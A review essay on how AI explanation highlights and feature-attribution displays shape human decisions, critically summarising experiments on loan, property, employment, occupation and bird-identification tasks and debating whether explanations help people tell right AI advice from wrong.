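Suppose now that the supplier of the loan software earns a fee for each approved loan. The bank makes £1,000 on each repaid loan and loses £5,000 on each default, so the officer should lend when the risk of default is below one in six. With the full file, she lends only to the 62% of applicants who have a clean record and a stable job. If she sees only what the software marks, the supplier can get many more loans approved without showing her anything false, provided it knows how she interprets the marks.

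| Supplier's rule | Naive officer lends to | Sophisticated officer lends to |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a stable job; failing that, a clean record; failing that, nothing | 94% | 72% |
| Mark a late payment only if the job is also unstable; otherwise nothing | 0% | 94% |

Under the first rule, the naive officer sees something reassuring about every applicant except those with both a late payment and an unstable job. The sophisticated officer is harder to mislead because she infers from a mark on the clean record that the applicant has no stable job. The second rule works on her because unmarked applicants have an average risk of 16.2%, just low enough for her to lend. It fails completely with the naive officer, who assumes that an unmarked applicant has a 20% risk and refuses the loan.

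When either officer lends to 94% of applicants, the bank's expected profit is £24 per applicant, compared with £336 if she had read the full files. The sophisticated officer gets this lower profit even though her estimates are correct on average and lending is her best choice given what she can see.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal the result once it is known. Fixed software could meet this condition if the officer knows its rule and the supplier cannot quietly change it. Guo and Spiess leave misaligned aims to future work, but they see some protection in highlights because they can only point to real entries, so a self-interested designer has to mislead mainly by omission. This protection helps most when the officer can open the rest of the file and has time to read it.

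## How a highlight changes the weight a person gives a feature

Software that highlights part of a loan application can sway a loan officer even after she has read the whole file. A red bar marking a late payment gives her no new information about the payment, but it can make the payment count for more in her decision and the applicant's stable job count for less. The weight she gives a feature is how strongly her decision depends on it. Researchers cannot observe this weight directly, so they usually collect many decisions and estimate how people's decisions change as the feature changes.

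### A formula for redirected attention

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, begin with how someone decides without help. If *x* lists the features of a case, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *w* lists the person's weights, her probability for "yes" is

$$H(x; w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

She answers yes if this is above one half. A highlight is a list *e* with a 1 for each marked feature and a 0 for each unmarked one. In the model, she forms one partial judgement from the marked features and another from the unmarked ones, then mixes them:

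$$p = \delta\,H(e \odot x;\, w) + (1-\delta)\,H((1-e) \odot x;\, w)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the features with a 0 drop out. The parameter δ, between 0 and 1, is the emphasis she puts on the marked features. Li and colleagues estimate a separate δ for each person. They do not know anyone's exact weights, so they average the formula over a range of weights learned from people who worked without AI.

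Suppose an officer thinks that a late payment adds 1.0 to the log-odds of default and a stable job subtracts 1.5. Without a highlight, she adds the two to get −0.5, a 38% risk of default, and predicts repayment. The formula has no starting rate, so an empty file counts as a 50% risk. She would put the risk at 73% based on the late payment alone and 18% based on the job alone. The table shows how the highlight mixes these two figures.

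| δ | Risk if the late payment is marked | Risk if the stable job is marked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 51% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 29% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 18% |

Highlighting the late payment reverses her prediction once δ passes 0.58, although her opinion of late payments stays the same. At δ = 0.5, the highlight never changes the prediction of someone with known weights, because the average of the two partial judgements is above one half exactly when the weights sum to more than zero.

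Mixing two judgements is different from multiplying the weight of the marked feature, and it can make a highlight lower the estimated risk even when both entries point to default. If each entry added 1.0 to the log-odds of default, the officer would put the risk at 88% without a highlight. With either entry marked, the formula gives 73%, whatever the value of δ. Few people would become less sure of a default because one of two bad entries was highlighted.

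To test the model, Li and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether patients had diabetes from six features, such as age and blood glucose. The AI, which used boosted trees, was right 87% of the time. Of the 202 workers who passed an attention check, 46 saw the two features that SHAP ranked as most influential on the AI's answer, but not the answer itself. Each worker judged 30 patients. The researchers fitted δ to half of each worker's decisions and predicted the other half.

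For people who saw highlights, the model predicted 71.5% of decisions correctly, compared with 72.8% for an ordinary logistic regression. It also assigned slightly lower probability to the decisions people made, though it did better on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. It held up better than the regression when there were few decisions to learn from.

The model was more successful for the 50 people who saw a recommendation and the AI's confidence without highlights, predicting 80.0% of their decisions against 76.8% for the best rival. But it uses a different formula for recommendations, which shifts the person's weights towards or away from the AI's answer in proportion to the AI's confidence, so the evidence for the highlight formula is weaker than the evidence for the framework as a whole. None of the rival models used the highlight formula with δ fixed at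 0.5, which would have shown how much the highlight itself contributed to the predictions.

### Weights before, during and after

In the nudge model, the highlight redirects attention without changing the person's beliefs. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested whether beliefs change too. In its first study, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest with borrowers who had already chosen, in an earlier experiment, whether they would repay. Participants who did not invest kept 10 units of money, while those who invested ended up with 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise.

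Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as competitiveness and patience. They made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with a machine-learning model's prediction, then decided about the first 10 borrowers again without help. The two groups differed only in the middle stage, when one saw just the prediction and the other also saw each trait's LIME score as a coloured bar. To isolate the effect of the bars, the researchers took the change in each trait's weight among people who saw them and subtracted the change among people who saw only predictions.

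| Trait | Its role in the AI's predictions | Change in weight with the bars on screen | Change after the bars had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong, against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strong, in favour of repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost none | −45% | No significant change |

Predictions alone had no significant lasting effect on the weight people gave any feature. People who saw the bars kept giving more weight to competitiveness and patience after the bars were removed, so they had learned from them.

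Despite what they learned, people who saw the bars made less accurate decisions overall, both during this stage and after it. While the bars were on screen, they gave the prediction itself 27% less weight. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who saw the bars refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% among people who saw only the prediction. The AI had already taken competitiveness into account and still expected repayment, but the long negative bar led people to count it again, like the officer who counts the late payment twice.

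People had relied most on agreeableness at the start. They gave it less weight while the bars showed it to be unimportant, then went back to relying on it. Bauer and colleagues suspected confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and discount information that does not. Another possibility is that a very short bar is easy to forget. The first study compared only three traits, so its results could not separate these explanations.

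### Property experts and the price of a balcony

In the second study, Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly by asking 153 German property experts how many euros per square metre three attributes added to a flat's listing price: its city (Frankfurt or Cologne), a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The experts then priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's price prediction, or with the prediction and its SHAP values in euros. Afterwards they stated their beliefs again.

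Experts who saw SHAP values changed their beliefs by €299 on average. The others changed theirs by about €166, whether or not they had seen predictions. To measure how far the explanations pulled people, the researchers treated each final belief as a mixture:

$$\text{final belief} = a \times \text{first belief} + (1-a) \times \text{SHAP value}$$

Here *a* measures how firmly the expert holds on to the first belief. Showing experts explanations moved roughly 25 percentage points of influence from the first belief to the SHAP value.

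How much a SHAP value shifted an expert's belief depended on whether it agreed in direction with the expert's first belief. If an expert was confident that an attribute raised prices, each extra €100 in a positive SHAP value raised the final belief by about €45. If the SHAP value was negative, each €100 moved the belief by only about €15. Among experts who were unsure of their first belief, the two cases did not differ significantly.

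Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because a Bayesian would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it was welcome. That holds if the expert already knows how reliable the AI is. An expert who is unsure can reasonably treat a surprising claim as a sign that the AI is unreliable. For example, an agent who has sold hundreds of flats with balconies at a premium has some reason to trust the software less if it shows balconies lowering prices. Confident experts would also show the most caution if they were reasoning this way, so the data fit both interpretations. To separate the two, researchers would have to tell experts exactly how accurate the explanations were.

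The new beliefs also carried over to a market where they might not apply. Each expert priced one last flat without help. It was in Chemnitz, an eastern German city whose housing market differs greatly from those of Frankfurt and Cologne.

| Green vote in the flat's district | No AI earlier | Predictions earlier | Predictions and SHAP values earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
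| High | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

Among experts who had seen SHAP values, the estimates for the two kinds of district were €2,952 apart. The AI had attributed a difference of only about €1,265 to Green voting in Frankfurt and Cologne. Part of the gap is probably noise, because each expert gave only one estimate, the groups were small, and the result for districts with a high Green vote was significant only at the 10% level. Seeing SHAP values did not make the experts' estimates less accurate. But a loan officer who learns from the bars that late payments matter greatly for car loans may well apply that belief to mortgages.

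### Employment counsellors and college graduates

Professionals may overrule a recommendation because they disagree with a highlight. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this in a public employment service in the European Union between October 2019 and June 2020. When someone registers as unemployed there, a counsellor must assess their risk of staying involuntarily unemployed for a year or more. The researchers trained an XGBoost model to estimate this risk and show it as a probability and a rating of low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it with their own.

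The researchers assigned three job centres to show their 79 counsellors SHAP features along with the probability and rating. The 77 counsellors at three other centres saw only the probability and rating. The SHAP display always listed six features. For a high rating, it listed the six that raised the predicted risk most, for a low rating the six that lowered it most, and for a medium rating three of each.

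Wan and colleagues then looked for a feature on which the counsellors and the model disagreed. Using the control group's data, they estimated which features were associated with a high rating from the model and which with a counsellor's decision to raise or lower a rating. College education stood out because the model linked it to a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors tended to lower the ratings of graduates.

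The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. For the control group, the researchers worked out which six features the display would have listed. When college education was not among the six, counsellors who saw explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the control group. When it was, the gap was 10.4 points wider (standard error 3.0), at about 14 points.

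Explanations also affected confidence, which counsellors rated from 1 to 5. When college education was on the list, counsellors who kept the high rating were about 0.17 points more confident than control counsellors who did the same. Those who changed it were about 0.06 points less confident.

### Did the conflict cause the errors?

Wan and colleagues argue that the display drew the counsellors' attention to the feature they disputed and away from the rest of the file, so they attributed too much to that feature. The experiment supports one part of this argument better than the others.

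In the regression, when college education was on the list, accuracy at the treated centres was about 7 points lower for ratings that counsellors kept and about 19 points lower for ratings they changed. This suggests that they chose the wrong ratings to overrule, though only the difference for changed ratings is statistically clear. Job markets may have differed between the centres, but if graduates near the treated centres simply found work more often, counsellors would look less accurate when they kept a high rating and more accurate when they lowered one.

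However, they might have been worse at judging graduates before the experiment began. Randomisation protects against such differences only when it covers many units, and this experiment randomised only six centres. There are just 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance 5% of the time. Wan and colleagues report a probability of less than 0.1%, but they calculated it from thousands of individual cases and do not mention adjusting for the similarity between cases from the same centre.

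Nobody randomised the conflict. College education was the only disputed feature, and it appeared on the list only when it raised the person's predicted risk. Other differences between these files and the rest, such as the kinds of jobs the applicants want, could have made explanations less useful in these cases. A cleaner experiment would hide college education from the display in a random half of these cases.

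The attention explanation is the least certain part, because the researchers did not measure what counsellors looked at or ask what they believed about graduates. A counsellor who saw the model count a degree against someone might have decided the model was unreliable and ignored its rating, without giving the degree any extra weight herself. Either response would lead her to lower the rating.

The counsellors' view of graduates also had some merit. In the control group, ratings that counsellors changed were 43 points less accurate than ratings they kept, but the gap was only 16 points when college education would have been on the list. Wan and colleagues accept that a conflict could improve decisions if people have information the model lacks.

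### Reasons people give for accepting or overruling

The counsellors' decisions alone do not show how they reasoned. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used AI advice. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. The AI was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. For some cases, every participant saw LIME highlights, and for others, they saw two similar past cases with the correct answers.

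The researchers found three kinds of intuition that led people to overrule the AI:

- **About the outcome.** One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn well, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. People whose own view was weak looked harder at the highlights and tended to accept the recommendation if they found nothing wrong with them.
- **About the features.** People objected when the AI gave a feature too much or too little weight. Some reinterpreted the case instead. One saw medical words highlighted beside the prediction "professor", decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted it.
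- **About the AI's limits.** Some participants distrusted a prediction when the highlights gave gender a large weight, or when the scores for and against it were nearly equal.

Participants had answered every case without AI earlier in the session, so Chen and colleagues could see when participants changed their minds. The table shows the combined totals for both tasks.

| AI's recommendation | Earlier answer | Final answer right with highlights | Final answer right with similar cases |
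|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |

People shown highlights switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 18 times out of 31. In eight of those cases they said they had little idea of the outcome, and in six they found the highlights reasonable. In the other four they disagreed with the highlights, for example because the marked words seemed meaningless, but still followed the AI.

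Highlights may also have interfered with reading. One participant said the marks made them "think less", and another scanned the pink and blue words instead of reading the biography. Similar cases were shown apart from the text, so people could form their own view first. They were also a clearer warning, since most people noticed when the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, but few commented when the highlight scores were evenly balanced.

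No group saw the recommendation without an explanation, so the study cannot show how many of the 18 changes the highlights caused. The participants were also unusually familiar with the technology, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI tools. The comparison with similar cases is more informative, because the same people saw AI recommendations in both conditions, but it is based on few decisions.

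### Gendered words and relevant words

Distrusting predictions that rely on gender is morally reasonable, but it may be a poor way to tell which predictions are wrong. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) examined this with an AI that predicted people's occupations from short biographies, in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Highlights affected how fair participants thought the AI was, and those perceptions were related to how often they followed its predictions.

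*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the study from the McCombs School of Business at De-Arteaga's university, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when the highlights marked gender than when they marked words relevant to the job. They overruled it because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

Suppose the AI highlights "she" and predicts that the writer of a biography is a nurse. The highlight is evidence that the model used gender, but not that the writer has some other job. A reader who switches to "doctor" because of it may be replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

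Schoeffer and colleagues found the opposite problem when the highlighted words looked relevant to the task. People then relied on the AI in a way that reinforced stereotypical errors. If the AI wrongly labels a female doctor a nurse and highlights "patients" and "clinic", the words seem sensible and the reader has no prompt to question the label. But those words fit both occupations, so they give little reason to prefer "nurse".

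### Differences between people

The same highlight can have a large effect on one person and almost none on another, partly because they differ in confidence. Bauer and colleagues' experts resisted contrary SHAP values mainly when they were sure of their first belief, and Chen and colleagues' participants deferred to the AI when they felt unsure. An explanation might also change that confidence, and von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) investigate whether explanations affect how people judge their own ability at a task and, through that, whether they delegate it to the AI.

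Thinking style may matter too. Li and colleagues gave participants three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They classed people who solved none as intuitive, one or two as moderately reflective, and all three as reflective. Highlights had a larger estimated effect on intuitive people than on moderately reflective ones. Recommendations shown from the start had the largest effect on reflective people, perhaps because they had noticed how often the AI was right.

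A bank could not safely use such a test to decide which officers should see highlights. Only 46 people in this experiment saw highlights. They were split among three thinking styles, and the difference between intuitive and fully reflective people was not statistically significant. The size of each person's effect also comes from the nudge formula, which predicted decisions with highlights no better than ordinary regression did.

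## Whether highlights help people tell right advice from wrong

A loan officer who sees red and green bars beside a recommendation may accept it more often. This helps when the recommendation is right and hurts when it is wrong, so experimenters have to count the two cases separately. The bars help her tell right advice from wrong only if they widen the gap between how often she accepts right recommendations and wrong ones.

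Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this gap. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI is right in a share *q* of cases. If the officer accepts a share *r* of its right recommendations and a share *w* of its wrong ones, her accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,r + (1-q)(1-w)$$

A display that makes every recommendation more convincing might raise *r* and *w* by the same amount *d*. Her accuracy then changes by *d*(2*q* − 1). If *d* is 10 percentage points and the AI is right 87% of the time, her accuracy rises by 7.4 points, although she is no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Her accuracy rises by 2 points if the AI is right 60% of the time, and stays the same if it is right half the time.

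### Matching the AI's accuracy to the person's

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed this weakness in earlier successes. In every study they compared, explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI would still have done better alone. The table gives three of their examples, as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
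|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 51.1 | 87.0 | 74.6 |
| Predicting income | 65 | 75 | 73 |
| Judging the nutritional content of food | 46 | 75 | 74 |

Because the AI was more accurate than the participants, anything that made them accept its advice more often would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore measured how accurate people were alone and chose cases on which the AI was about equally accurate. Accepting all of the AI's advice would then have improved scores little, and the person and the AI had more chances to correct each other's mistakes.

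The study's 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI's explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the reasoning questions, where highlighting could not easily show that two statements contradict each other. The control group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. This is a more demanding comparison than showing the recommendation alone, because people can already use the confidence score to judge when the AI is likely to be wrong.

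People and AI together were more accurate than either alone in every condition with AI support, so the tasks allowed complementary performance. But adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the confidence score. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

When these gains and losses cancel out, people can still have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI is right three times out of four on a yes-or-no question. For the gains and losses to balance, the acceptance rate for its wrong recommendations has to rise three times as much as the rate for its right ones. The highlight would then have narrowed the gap between the two rates, though it was meant to widen it.

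Bansal and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a pilot study with 50 beer reviews and a logistic regression classifier. One group of 50 workers saw only the classifier's recommendation and confidence, another also saw the words that most supported the recommendation, and a third saw words for both answers in different colours. Highlighting only the supporting words made workers more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. The effect was weaker when the opposing words were highlighted too. One review began with praise and ended with criticism, and the researchers suggest that a reader who saw only the opening sentence highlighted could easily stop reading there.

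### People who have already given an answer

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 online participants to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. They recorded each participant's first answer before showing the AI's recommendation, so they could count how often people abandoned that answer for right advice and how often for wrong advice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Participants saw its recommendation either alone or with one of three presentations of feature attribution scores: red and green colouring on the important entries in the student's record, a bar chart, or a written description.

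Accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. They could therefore distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, but the displays did not clearly improve on this. Coloured entries had no significant effect on switching. Bar charts and text made people more likely to switch, and the figures that Spillner and colleagues give for particular groups suggest that the extra switching was not selective:

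| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded inexperienced participants almost as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right. The bar chart seems to have done worse, but the researchers did not test the differences between these group figures.

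Another flaw in the comparison between displays is that the AI changed along with the display. For the coloured entries and the group without explanations, the researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance, then derived importance scores to fit them. The bars and text came from a real linear model with SHAP values, so only those two displays tested genuine attributions.

Spillner and colleagues expected people to read the explanations carefully, and hid an instruction in one of them to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who received this test, 87% missed the instruction. They had little reason to read further, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's output when it agreed with them. This limits how much a highlight can help when a person and the AI make the same mistake, because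 the person won't look closely at the recommendation or the highlight.

In Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs, using reference pictures of each species. The AI, an image-recognition network, identified 7 of the 12 correctly. After their first answer, participants saw the AI's suggestion alone, with a SHAP heatmap, with the two most similar training images, or with those two images and heatmaps on them.

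| What people saw | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Took right advice after a wrong answer | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heatmap | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar images | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Similar images with heatmaps | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The heatmap group did slightly worse than the suggestion-only group on both measures of reliance, but neither difference was statistically significant. With roughly 70 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the study cannot rule out a modest benefit or harm. Its scoring also pulls the averages towards 50%, because anyone who never faced the situation a measure covers was given 50% on that measure.

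Similar images had a clearer effect, making the AI more persuasive whether its advice was right or wrong. People who saw them accepted more right advice than those who saw only heatmaps, but also gave up more right answers than those who saw no explanation.

A second task suggests that understanding the AI better might not have solved this. The same participants guessed which bird species the AI had chosen for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and the similar images matched its answer, people who saw those images identified its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only heatmaps. Yet similar images had led people to abandon more correct answers in the first task, so these images can help people recognize the AI's answer without helping them see that it is wrong.

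### Trust in a coin toss

An AI that does no better than chance is a severe test of whether people can judge its advice. In March 2025, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI was a random forest that had been 98% accurate in testing, but the researchers altered some of the input data so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants saw a SHAP explanation with each recommendation.

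On average, participants corrected 0.60 wrong answers by following the AI and changed 1.00 right answers to wrong ones, so its advice lowered their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Based on the published correlations, people who saw SHAP values made about 0.08 more helpful switches and 0.29 more harmful ones over the 12 cars than the other group. Both differences could be due to chance, with p-values of roughly 0.6 and 0.14.

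Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a model of how the explanations worked. People who found the AI transparent tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Among people with similar attitudes, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. The researchers infer that transparency helps people scrutinise an AI but also lulls them into relying on it.

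The experiment does not establish that chain of causes, because the researchers randomly assigned the SHAP display but not people's feelings about it. They measured those feelings in a survey after the 12 decisions, so someone who had often followed the AI may have called it competent to justify having done so. The data also don't show that transparency encourages harmful switches more than helpful ones, since its total association with each was almost the same (0.173 for harmful and 0.174 for helpful).

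### Easy and hard decisions

Highlights might help in some cases and mislead in others, and an average would not show this. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) looked for such a pattern by varying how hard it was to choose between the possible answers. In June 2023, 200 online participants read short biographies and picked each person's profession from five options. The AI was a logistic regression model, and 97 participants also saw LIME highlights of the words that counted most for and against its prediction.

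The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they answered without AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

The 0.2 is there because with five options, at least a fifth of people must choose the most popular one. Difficulty is therefore 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. For the easiest biography, 92% of people agreed on a profession, and for the hardest, about 47% did. Because difficulty measures how hard it is to choose an answer, a biography counts as easy even if nearly everyone chooses the same wrong one.

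The AI's predictions were wrong for all 14 biographies in the analysis, and the researchers had picked biographies where most people would not have made the same mistake unaided. People accepted the wrong prediction more often as difficulty rose. For easy biographies, they accepted it less often with highlights than without. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose and seemed to reverse for the hardest biographies. The change with difficulty was statistically significant (p = 0.039).

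The evidence for a benefit on easy cases is too weak to state it as fact, as the paper's subtitle does. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the increase in agreement with the wrong AI did not differ significantly between the two displays in any group. A similar analysis found that the effect of highlights on accuracy did not vary significantly with difficulty (p = 0.118).

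The analysis also left out the AI's right predictions. Participants saw 14 of these so that the AI would seem reasonably reliable, but the paper does not report how they responded to them. Highlights that made people generally more sceptical would lead them to reject more wrong advice on easy cases, but also more right advice. Without the results for right predictions, readers cannot tell whether the highlights helped people distinguish right advice from wrong or only made them trust the AI less.

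People's knowledge of the subject may matter, as well as the difficulty of the case. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin with two prediction tasks, in which feature scores led to more appropriate reliance only in the task that participants knew more about. This finding fits the earlier conclusion that a highlight is useful only to someone who can judge whether the marked features make sense. It is also one of the clearer positive results for feature attributions.

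### Positive results and the wider average

Some apparent successes come from looking only at cases where the AI was right. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed decisions by 242 people about loans and job applicants. When the AI was right, people who saw feature scores for the individual case were more accurate than people who saw a summary of the model's rules (odds ratio 1.46). High AI confidence had a larger effect (odds ratio 2.83). But when the AI is right, accuracy only measures agreement with it, and the comparison had no group without an explanation. For wrong predictions made with low confidence, the effect appeared to depend on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, but that finding rests on 133 decisions and is too uncertain to guide a design.

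Casolin and colleagues describe a more encouraging result by Schemmer and colleagues. In a text classification task with two possible answers, people whose first answer was wrong accepted right advice more often when it came with a feature-based explanation. People whose first answer was right were not significantly worse at keeping it when the advice was wrong. If both findings are accurate, the explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. Casolin and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their own heatmaps, and they suggest that images and a larger choice of answers may make a difference.

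Across the literature, the average benefit is small or absent. Guo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which roughly half the studies provided explanations, and these did not significantly improve decisions. The meta-analysis covers explanations of every type, so it doesn't show whether highlights alone help. Explanations could also have no average benefit if they make people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

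### Explanations as a way to check the answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* proposes a single reason for these disappointing results. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the recommendation is correct. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which rarely shows whether the answer is true.

Their main example is a maze. The AI's answer is that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, and its explanation is a line marking the proposed route. Finding a route may take a long search, but following the line takes a few seconds, and if it never crosses a wall, the answer must be right. Many problems in computer science have solutions that are similarly hard to find but easy to check. If the line does cross a wall, the explanation is bad, but the answer could still be right because another route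 may exist.

A person who can check answers can benefit even from a very poor AI. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If its explanations let her recognise every right answer, she accepts those and solves the remaining 90% herself:

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

She is now more accurate than before and far more accurate than the AI. If she could not check the AI's advice, she would do best to ignore it.

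Highlights can help a reader check an AI's answer in some tasks but not in others. If the AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that confirms it, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. But if the AI says a film review is positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the rest of the review may still condemn the film. The reader has to read the whole review to check the answer, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her.

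A highlight can sometimes expose a serious fault, as when software diagnoses lung cancer and marks something outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps much. An AI is often wrong for reasons that look sensible, so the highlight doesn't reveal the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the person may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to solve the case from the beginning, so the AI has saved her no time.

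They support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. By their classification, the explanation allowed verification in five of these and did not in the other 24. In all five, people with AI outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. People with AI did so in only three of the 24, and in those three they had also done so without explanations.

Feature attributions account for 20 of the 29 results, and Fok and Weld classify all 20 as not allowing verification. The only highlight among the five successes is the path through a maze. That path shows a proposed solution rather than scoring how much each part of the maze influenced the AI, so its success is little evidence in favour of heatmaps.

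The split in these results is suggestive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the outcomes were published. The five successes also differ from the rest in other ways, since most involve answering questions with written arguments. A firmer test would keep the task the same and vary only how easily people can check the answer. Fok and Weld propose one in which the AI picks which of three exits has the shortest path. They predict that drawing only the path to the chosen exit won't help, because the path to another exit might be shorter, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit will.

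### Improving a decision without verifying it

A loan officer cannot verify whether an applicant will repay when she decides on the loan. A highlight might still improve her lending decisions. This fits Guo and colleagues' objection, noted earlier, that an explanation can be useful without helping people verify the advice.

They replace the question of whether people can verify an answer with that of how much better people could decide. For example, with the earlier loan figures of a £1,000 gain on each repaid loan and a £5,000 loss on each default, the best policy without any information is to refuse every applicant.

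| Information the officer uses | Best policy | Expected profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse everyone | £0 |
| Job only | Lend to anyone with a stable job | £240 |
| Whole file | Lend only if the job is stable and the payment record clean | £336 |

Guo and colleagues define three quantities. The *theoretic value* is the gain available to an ideal reasoner who uses every feature, here £336. The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain that the person's own judgement has not captured. It is £96 for an officer who overlooks payment records and zero for one who already uses the whole file. The *behavioral value* is the improvement that an experiment measures when real people see the explanation. If the bars raised the first officer's profit by £20 per applicant, they would have achieved about a fifth of the possible £96.

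If a bar made her notice every late payment, the bank would earn the full £96. She still could not say which applicants would default, so she would have verified nothing. This is a counterexample to the claim that explanations must support verification to be useful for decisions.

It isn't a counterexample to everything Fok and Weld argue, because their goal is complementary performance. The lender's model already uses both entries and could earn £336 without the officer, so noticing the late payments only lets her match it. To do better, she needs information the model lacks, like the bank's error in the earlier example. The two accounts therefore partly address different questions, since a highlight can improve a person's decisions without making them better than those of the AI she is supposed to oversee.

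Whether it is useful to help a person match the model's performance depends on why the person is involved. An officer who only matches the model adds cost if the bank could legally let the model decide, but bringing her up to the model's standard is a benefit if the law requires a human decision. Fok and Weld accept this and add that explanations may help in such settings because they make people more willing to trust a recommendation.

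### Medical decisions

Doctors make many decisions of this type, in which they must take responsibility for an answer they cannot confirm on the spot. The evidence so far resembles that from other fields. Bansal and colleagues included in their comparison an experiment on predicting the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in the oxygen level of the blood. It measured accuracy as the chance that a case with the condition receives a higher risk estimate than one without it. People alone scored 0.66, people with the AI and its explanations 0.78, and the AI alone 0.81. Fok and Weld list a study of sepsis treatment in which feature scores likewise failed to produce complementary performance. In another clinical study, cited by Casolin and colleagues, people accepted recommendations at about the same rate whether they saw feature scores or similar cases.

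None of these three results shows how clinicians responded to right advice and to wrong advice separately. The improvement on hypoxaemia could come from better judgement or from moving closer to a more accurate AI.

Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate how much an explanation could help at best. In their example, a physician decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. An ideal reasoner who knew each patient's features would score about 0.12 higher than one who treated every patient the same way, an improvement of roughly a quarter. An explanation could therefore improve the decision.

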